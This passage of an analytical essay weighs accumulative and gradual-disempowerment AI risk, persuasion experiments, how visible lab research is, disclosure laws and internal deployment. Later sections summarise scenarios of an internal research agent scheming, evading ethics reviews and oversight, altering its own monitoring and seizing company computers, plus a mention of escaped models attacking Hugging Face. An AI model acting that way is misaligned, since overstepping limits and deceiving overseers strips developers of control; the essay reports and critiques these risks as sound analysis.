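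Her scenario, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies, where people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

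Attackers then use AI to hit power grids on three continents. The blackouts interrupt essential services and crash financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose errors had been minor in normal conditions, begin to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

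Such harms could matter more together than apart. Suppose, for example, that each of the five reduces the size of shock that society can survive by 10 per cent, and that shocks twice as large are half as common. Any one harm then makes a fatal shock about 11 per cent more likely. All five together reduce the size of shock that society can survive to 59 per cent of its original level (0.9⁵) and make a fatal shock 69 per cent more likely. If each harm also made the others worse, as Kasirzadeh expects, the increase would be larger.

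The scenario is a poor illustration of accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the shock she chose leaves billions of people without electricity. An attack on that scale might well pass the $10 trillion threshold even if it struck a healthy society. The AI in her scenario is also far more capable than today's, since it has replaced people in nearly 40 per cent of jobs and maintains and improves itself. That job share is a little short of Karnofsky's condition about most jobs. Much of the damage would therefore come from systems somewhere between present-day and transformative AI.

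### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that may not need a shock. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot ignore all of them for long.

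As AI takes over this work, people lose that influence. A state that drew its revenue from automated companies and policed its streets with machines would have little to fear from a general strike. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in others, because whoever controls the economy can influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their say over the institutions that shape their lives. This would meet the existential threshold even if nobody died.

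The process could advance through small improvements, with no single breakthrough. But for it to run to completion, AI would have to outcompete people at almost everything society needs them for. Present-day AI is far from doing so, and a company whose agents fail at half their tasks still needs staff.

AI that could do nearly all human work would meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs, so gradual disempowerment is mainly a risk from transformative AI. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment therefore has reason to accept the magnitude claim. A slow catastrophe can still require very capable systems, although this one is easy to mistake for a risk from present-day AI because it is slow and could start with small changes.

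### Can chatbots change minds a little at a time?

Kasirzadeh expects AI assistants to put constant pressure on what people believe. AI is persuasive in conversations that people have agreed to have. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked AI models and human persuaders to win strangers over to positions on British policy. Each stranger exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

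The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on research, and could win a £1,000 prize. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the humans did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children.

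Much of AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to Kasirzadeh's scenario. They built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without the covert persuasion, and one of them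 finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Velez and colleagues treated one of their survey questions as a vote on basic income. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on this measure could be zero. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the covert arguments rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after Velez and colleagues added features to get people talking about the economy. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject. The arguments were also brief, and even among people who received one, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's.

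The effect showed no clear sign of growing over the eight weeks, which may be the most important result for accumulative risk. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried to manipulate its customers this way might lose some of them.

But eight weeks is short compared with the years in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and a company could train a model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it to be. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close election. However, Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects. A society could also stop agreeing on basic facts without a chatbot changing anyone's mind about policy. Neither experiment tested the social media feeds that worry Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, or whether fake videos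 make people distrust real ones.

### Would AI be to blame for missing jobs?

The evidence on work is harder to interpret because nobody has run an experiment. Suppose the United States had a million fewer white-collar jobs than if its earlier trend had continued, because employers had hired fewer people rather than laid workers off. AI would be an obvious possible cause.

Higher interest rates can also discourage hiring, and companies that overhired in a boom may hire few people for years afterwards. It is especially hard to explain why jobs were never created, because no employer had to give a reason for cutting them.

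The productivity gain that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for 2024, between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent, gives a rough idea of how many jobs AI could have replaced. About 160 million people work in the United States, so if employers had used the whole gain to cut staff while producing the same amount, they would have needed between 200,000 and 1.4 million fewer workers. AI could therefore explain between a fifth of the supposed gap and all of it. The share would be smaller if employers used some of the saved hours to produce more, but people also use AI more now than in 2024, which would make it larger.

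Even if AI caused the whole gap, Kasirzadeh's scenario of eliminating 40 per cent of American jobs would mean losing 64 times as many, about 64 million. But the political effects may not depend on what caused the losses. As Jedlička observes, unrest depends on whom the public holds responsible, and graduates who cannot find a first job may blame AI whether or not it is at fault.

### Does the damage last?

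Harms add up only if they arrive faster than society repairs them. Suppose that AI does two points of damage to society each year, on a scale where 100 means complete breakdown, and that society repairs a fixed share of the accumulated damage annually. The damage then levels off at:

annual damage ÷ share repaired each year

| Share repaired each year | Damage after 10 years | Damage after 30 years | Eventual level |
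|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| 2% | 18 | 45 | 100 |
| None | 20 | 60 | Keeps rising |

If an ordinary shock would make society collapse once the damage reached 40, a society that repaired 10 per cent of its damage each year would never reach that level, but one that repaired 2 per cent would reach it after about 25 years. The yearly harm is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell which case we are in from evidence that AI does harm.

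Kasirzadeh hypothesises that accumulated harm will reduce society's capacity to correct itself, which implies that the share of harm repaired will fall. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who dislike what a technology does to them usually organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. On this view, the share repaired could rise as the damage becomes more obvious.

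It is uncertain how much such resistance achieves. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest permanently stopping automation in an industry, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that grew out of such worries. Jedlička does not think resistance would necessarily make society safer. He can imagine a violent conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has left without work or influence. Such a conflict might prevent gradual disempowerment but still be a catastrophe.

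Past collapses are also somewhat reassuring, since many civilisations have fallen without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 showed. This is a good reason to expect wider damage, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent. The same connections helped scientists share the virus's genetic sequence and develop vaccines within a year, and most economies recovered. To meet the existential threshold, a collapse would also have to destroy the capacity to rebuild, and Kasirzadeh does not explain how that would happen in her scenario.

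### Could anything be a risk factor?

Almost anything bad makes some catastrophe slightly more likely or the response to it slightly weaker. Confusing tax forms would count as a risk factor if they took up time that officials could have spent preparing for a pandemic. Kasirzadeh tries to avoid this problem by limiting her hypothesis to "critically significant" harms. She accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, but she offers no test for telling which ones do.

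Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a first comparison of the paths from smaller harms to catastrophe. They consider rivalry between states especially important because it contributes to five of the six sources of risk in their diagram, whereas AI surveillance leads only to a lasting repressive regime. They say such conclusions are highly uncertain, since one strong connection can matter more than five weak ones.

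It would be more useful to know how much the chance of catastrophe would fall if the harm disappeared. Suppose that, without AI, pandemics and wars had a 3 per cent chance of killing 10 million people over ten years. If the mistrust that AI spreads made such a disaster 10 per cent more likely, removing it would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points, which is substantial compared with a d of 1 per cent. If the mistrust made disaster only 0.1 per cent more likely, removing it would lower the risk by 0.003 points and would hardly be worth considering as a way to prevent catastrophe. Mistrust would count as a risk factor in both cases, and no available evidence shows which is closer to the truth.

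### A threshold nobody can see

Nobody has measured how much damage society can take before an ordinary shock makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating these thresholds to later work, and proposes using historical comparisons, expert judgement, computer simulations and continuous monitoring to look for them. She answers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful by arguing that the risks really are complex, and that a simpler model would miss how they interact. That is a fair defence of studying accumulative risk, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk. She also sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk. Nobody can measure either one, though, so even if she is right, they may not be equally likely.

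Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that a lack of alarming events should not reassure us. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced the cash they kept in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept withstanding shocks and nothing prompted stricter rules. By the time trouble was visible, reserves were too low everywhere. If AI weakens society in the same way, small accidents may do too little damage to serve as a warning. Vredenburgh is responding to one of the survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, in which an accident leads governments to ban more powerful AI.

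Central banks use stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden loss. Vredenburgh wants similar methods for AI's effects on society. Some of these tests would be straightforward, such as making a hospital work without its computers for a day. It would be much harder to test whether people would believe a public health warning during a real emergency, because trust can't be looked up in accounts the way a bank's reserves can.

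Vredenburgh also doubts that precaution would help. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. A regulator who considered one hospital's scheduling system would approve it because it would bring a clear benefit and almost no risk. The regulator would approve the next thousand systems for the same reason, even if together they made hospitals dangerously dependent on AI. So whether the principle requires caution depends on how many decisions the regulator considers at once.

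Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a problem in practical politics, but not that it defeats the principle. They argue that a careful regulator would count how each year's use of AI makes later uses more likely and harder to reverse. The total risk would eventually pass whatever limit the regulator had set, and the principle would then require a ban. They accept that it may be difficult to tell when the risk has passed that limit.

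## How much AI research can outsiders see?

A regulator can weigh the risks of a hospital's scheduling system because the hospital bought it and its staff use it, but may not know that an unreleased model exists. This is the worry behind the claim that AI research is less visible than AI applications. We can check that claim without estimating any risks, because whether research is less visible is a separate question from whether it is more dangerous.

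AI research is arguably less visible to outsiders than AI products are. Millions of people use a popular product, and some of them complain, write reviews or look for flaws. A research project has no customers, so outsiders learn about it only if the researchers publish, somebody talks or something goes wrong. A dangerous advance could therefore remain known to only a few dozen people for months.

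"Visible" can mean that anyone can look at the research or that people actually do. A university group that posts all its papers online may have only twenty readers, and a famous company may keep its methods secret despite worldwide attention, so it makes sense to consider universities and companies separately.

### Counting projects from public information

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, twice tried to find every active project to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* listed 45 projects in 30 countries in 2017, and the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* listed 72 in 37 countries.

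Most of that rise came from better searching. The later survey added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it took suggestions from readers. GCRI also recounted the projects active in 2017 and found 70. Of those, 57 were still going in 2020, and 15 new ones had started, so the total had risen only to 72.

The recount roughly measures how much outsiders can see. A specialist who tried to find every project had missed at least 25 of 70, although there was public information about all of them. Many of the missed projects were probably minor, since those in the later survey tended to be smaller. GCRI saw no sign of a large government or military project, but neither survey could have found a project that published nothing.

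Both surveys found that academic projects paid little attention to safety. The typical academic project aimed to advance knowledge and did no safety work, while a cluster of corporate projects said they wanted to benefit humanity and did some. This is weak evidence that the academic projects were dangerous, because a small group nowhere near building a general system might have had nothing to make safe. The companies' stated aims also shouldn't be taken at face value. GCRI noted that few of the companies mentioned profit, though many presumably sought it.

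Most projects in the 2017 survey published their code. This made them easy to inspect but not necessarily safer, because anyone in the world could continue the work.

### What universities can still afford

In 2017 one of the three largest AI projects, the Human Brain Project in Lausanne, was academic. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Companies now build the leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of estimates of how much computation went into training each notable model. In a December 2026 summary of that database by Our World in Data, the seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The highest is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra.

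A university with 1,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 75 years to train GPT-6 Astra. In three months, it could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is enough for serious research on how models learn and fail, but not enough to build a model that competes with the best.

The gap is also growing. According to Our World in Data, the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A university that doubled its computing power every year would be about ten times further behind after three years.

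University researchers can still study open-weight models, buy access to commercial ones and invent methods that companies later use at scale. Most of them want to publish what they find, because their careers depend on it. Their results usually become public, though often some time after the work is done. When people outside the field don't know about this research, it is mostly because few of them read it.

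### What companies show, and when

Companies publish some research papers, and they usually release a major model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what safeguards it has. Outside evaluators provide more information. For example, the AI Security Institute's tests on Zero Energy showed what GPT-6.2 Astra could do with its safeguards off, which ordinary customers could not have found out. But system cards are normally published when the product is released, and evaluators depend on the company for access to anything unreleased.

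In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders a rare view of their internal progress. On 22 November OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of four is as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Log-perplexity, which developers also call pretraining loss, is the logarithm of perplexity.

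Using data analysed by the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it. Customers used the new models as they came out but could not see this measure of progress accelerating, and they learned of the acceleration about nine months after it began. They also cannot easily check it, because the test data came from OpenAI's own code.

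Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he wrote that "labs rarely share this kind of data." The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, as the Chinese news outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On a combined measure of ability, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by its products would therefore have underestimated it.

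These disclosures support the visibility claim for companies, although the delays they reveal lasted months, not years. The disclosures also depended on the companies' goodwill. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Pachocki decided that shared safety measures were more urgent, but another company could decide the opposite and disclose nothing.

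Loss curves also leave out part of the research. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. A company could use that stage to make its models much more capable without changing the published curve.

Other proposals would show outsiders how a company divides its effort. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they allocate their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 19 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 per cent for research on making models more capable. If real companies are similar, they use most of their computing power for work that customers never see.

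### Guessing a model's size from outside

Outsiders often have to estimate even basic facts about products already on sale. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation, and many of those are the newest leading models.

Existing public estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point on social media and, according to 机器之心, added that the true figure was often far lower.

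backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started a discussion of these figures on the forum LessWrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had previously estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Such estimates start from clues like a model's price and how efficiently its chips probably run. From those, outsiders guess the number of active parameters, the adjustable values that the model uses on each piece of text, and then the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A standard rule of thumb gives the total:

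training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Nesov's old and new guesses about the Opus 4 models show how sensitive the result is.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Cutting the parameters by less than a third and halving the tokens per parameter makes the total about four times smaller. Nesov revised the guess to match Anthropic's statement, so it could still be wrong about any particular model.

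A lower figure means that outsiders had underestimated how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and that a smaller organisation that knew the same methods could build something comparable. backslashN thought this was very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models still took more than 10^26 operations to train. This is possible because Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all of them.

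### When staff speak out

Employees know things that outsiders cannot learn from estimates, but they can lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

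The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way people had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

People outside OpenAI can't easily tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it in a way that frightens people. If the remaining staff conclude that contact with an evaluator is risky, evaluators will learn less, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

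Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to report back monthly on what they are doing about them. It is unclear whether these provisions would cover an ordinary conversation with an outside evaluator. They also depend on an employee recognising a problem, understanding why it matters to a regulator and accepting the risk to their career.

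### What the law makes companies disclose

Most product law is based on the assumption that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale. But a developer may rely on a model in internal deployment for months without selling it. Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules deal with such models: the European Union's AI Act, together with its code of practice for general-purpose AI; SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

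| Rules | Do they reach internal use? | What officials learn about internal systems | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, since "putting into service" includes a company's own use | A high-level safety framework, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | No register of developers |
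| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for models with a link to the state | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 72 hours | The register lists developers but not their internal systems, and whistleblowers have no protection |
| Proposed federal act | Partly | Code, training data and model weights, if officials ask | The ban on breaking the rules applies only once a model leaves the company |

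The two American state laws come closest to covering internal deployment. Both require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". If a company tested a model in January, let a few engineers use it in February and depended on it by June, it might not be clear when the duty began.

Internal models can also change a lot between scheduled reports. Suppose a company updates a model every day, and each update makes it 1 per cent better at some dangerous task. No single update looks important, but after 90 days the model is about 2.4 times as good. Under both state laws the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, so officials might hear nothing until the next quarterly summary, which would not include the underlying test results.

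The federal bill appears to give officials the deepest access, since they could demand a model's code and weights. But they would first have to know which company to ask. Officials can learn about a product from users, journalists and competitors, but they won't know about an internal model until somebody discloses it. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because officials need information to establish their authority and need authority to get the information.

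Other industries have partly solved this problem. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power stations with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans before they test a drug on people. Drug companies do this even though they, like AI companies, have trade secrets to protect. Kwon and Casper suggest giving officials the underlying test data under confidentiality rules, or requiring AI companies to keep records, open to inspectors, of every change to a system.

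### What changed during 2026

Kwon and Casper described the rules as they stood in January 2026. By October, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a law on transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Trump administration, by contrast, has concentrated on winning the AI race with China and removing rules that it sees as obstacles to innovation.

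California said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill. The public found out about the attack anyway, but its victim was an outside company. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, the incident might never have become public.

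Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the approach behind SB 53 "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, and officials check what the companies tell them. The aim is to gather enough evidence to write better laws later, without guessing now or waiting until something goes badly wrong. Kwon and Casper's comparison suggests that in early 2026 the law relied much more on trusting companies than on checking what they disclosed.

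California has since begun to address this. Its governor signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that go further. Companies would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and prepare ways to shut down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit AI that designs its own successors. If the legislature adopts these proposals, officials could learn about a dangerous model while it is still in the laboratory.

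### Powerful models below the legal threshold

Another gap is that, judging by Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, are apparently not frontier models under California's SB 53. The law counts a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figures include that later training too.

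Anthropic probably remains subject to the law. According to National Law Review, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The strictest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and providing a channel for staff concerns, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Several other duties apply specifically to frontier models, such as the transparency report before release and the assessment of risks from internal use. A company may meet these for its smaller models too, but the law does not seem to require it. A developer that had never crossed the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable its models were.

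The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, so it would catch a model trained with half of California's figure. Both thresholds still lose force as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that the methods introduced in 2026 made computation about three times as effective. If that happened every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would require:

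| Year | Operations needed | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2027 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Just |
| 2028 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. A lower threshold would cover more capable models and many harmless ones. Kwon and Casper discuss basing the rules on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work. Such rules would relate more directly to the danger, but officials would have to rely on the company's account of how it uses its models. A limit based on pretraining loss, as Pachocki proposes, has a similar weakness unless someone outside the company can check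 the measurement.

Universities could also take part in this research again if training needed less computation. The imaginary university with 1,000 chips could perform 3.7 × 10^24 operations in about three and a half months. By 2028, if the companies' methods had become public, it could use that much computation to build a model as capable as those California meant to regulate in 2025, and it would stay below both thresholds.

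## Is AI in the laboratory more dangerous than AI in public use?

Research that few people can see may still be harmless. A university group could spend years developing a better way to sort photographs without anyone outside the field noticing or needing to. The visibility claim therefore also depends on AI in the laboratory being more dangerous than AI in public use.

AI in the laboratory and AI in public use are often the same models. Most released models spend some time inside the company first, and the company usually keeps using them after release. It therefore makes sense to ask when in a model's life each kind of danger is greatest.

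### How internal systems differ from released ones

A company's best model is usually not yet available to the public. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues think this period has since shortened (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Outside evaluators had only three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, though OpenAI may have been using it for longer.

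Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Companies train their products to refuse dangerous requests, but they keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Researchers need these versions to find out what a model can do, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gives another reason for the weaker safeguards. An unsafe product drives away customers and damages a company's reputation, so the company has less incentive to spend money on safeguards for a model that only its staff use.

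Internal models can also have access to more of the developer's systems. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal agent may be able to read and change the company's code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. Stix and colleagues warn that, unless the company sets limits, an agent might be able to alter its own weights or the software that monitors it.

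Much of this access exists because companies use AI to build more AI. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They describe internal deployment as upstream of public use, because a fault that an agent introduces into the next model's training could reach millions of customers. The danger depends more on the work a model does than on whether the model is secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that companies report on any model that does such work, including models that are also on sale.

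### An AI researcher with aims of its own

Stix and colleagues describe two ways internal use could end in disaster. In one, a company tells an AI system to improve the company's AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it harder projects and more computing power. It meets obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who disagree about its instructions. Getting around these obstacles helps the system succeed, and its training rewards success. Eventually it gathers resources and avoids oversight whatever its task, and it hides this because the developers would stop it.

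Stix and colleagues say an AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Such a system could sabotage safety research or influence how the company that built it trains later systems. It might gain control of the company's computers and use them to attack infrastructure in many countries. By then the developers might be unable to take back control.

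They also worry that automated research would leave people little time to notice. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can match last year's result with a third of the computation. If AI raised this to nine times a year, the time t needed for a year's normal progress would be given by:

9^t = 3, so t = 0.5 years

Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress. But these gains compound, so algorithms that become nine times as efficient each year are improving only twice as fast as algorithms that become three times as efficient. If research went three times as fast, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient each year, and a year's normal progress would take four months.

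The scenario has the same weakness as other arguments from instrumental convergence. A system that learns to avoid a slow legal review has a reason to avoid other legal reviews, but it would not necessarily try to take over the company. The developers would also have to keep rewarding the behaviour through many rounds of training without noticing it. However, the common objection that a capable system would have no way to acquire power does not apply here, because the company gives the system the access its work requires.

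### A company that gains power unseen

In the other scenario, a company's AI does exactly as it is told and becomes good enough to improve itself through better software alone. Outsiders usually watch for new data centres and large orders of chips, but this company would need neither. It could build a workforce of millions of AI agents before any government knew that such agents existed.

Stix and colleagues think the company could then outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry. Regulators would be too slow to respond, and the company's AI workers would never strike. The company might gain political power without seeking it if governments came to depend on its systems for intelligence or defence. Or an executive and a few trusted researchers might seize power deliberately. A traditional coup needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot, while an AI-enabled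 one might need only a handful.

The company would find it hard to keep its power secret once it used it, since taking over whole industries would attract attention. Its lead over rivals might also be too small. If its algorithms became nine times as efficient each year and its rivals' became three times as efficient, its lead would be threefold after one year and ninefold after two. A threefold lead is like having three times as many chips, which would be a large commercial advantage but probably not enough to overthrow a government. The scenario becomes more plausible if progress keeps accelerating, or if only the leading company reaches the point where its AI needs no human help.

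Both scenarios require AI that can do most AI research unaided. Such a system would probably be transformative, or soon lead to one that was. The scenarios therefore support the visibility claim only to the extent that companies are getting close to building one.

### How much research agents already do

Delaney and colleagues break the danger from an internal AI system into means, motive and opportunity. To cause serious harm, the system must have the ability to do it, a tendency to act against its developers' intentions, and enough access to succeed.

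The best evidence about means comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in OpenAI's research organisation worked. Until June, the agents' total hours had been lower than the staff's.

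OpenAI updated its figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 35 per cent of the longer tasks in October. They would have completed only 21 per cent if each longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, so length seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may keep the hardest long ones for themselves. OpenAI cautions that changes in what people delegate could also explain part of the improvement since March.

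People still do much of the important work. Between January and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people decided which results to pursue and when to release a model.

The parts that people still do limit how much agents can speed up the whole. If agents did a share a of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the greatest possible speed-up would be:

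1 / (1 − a)

Automating half of the work would at most double the speed of research, while automating 90 per cent could make it ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few. Computing power also limits the speed, because an experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week still needs them when an agent designs it.

AI seems to speed up work at Anthropic as well. Charnock and colleagues report that its staff became four times as productive, on average, with an internal model called Claude Mythos Preview. That figure is self-reported, so it may be too high, but the direction is clear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of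 METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the danger may also get harder to measure.

### Misbehaviour inside OpenAI

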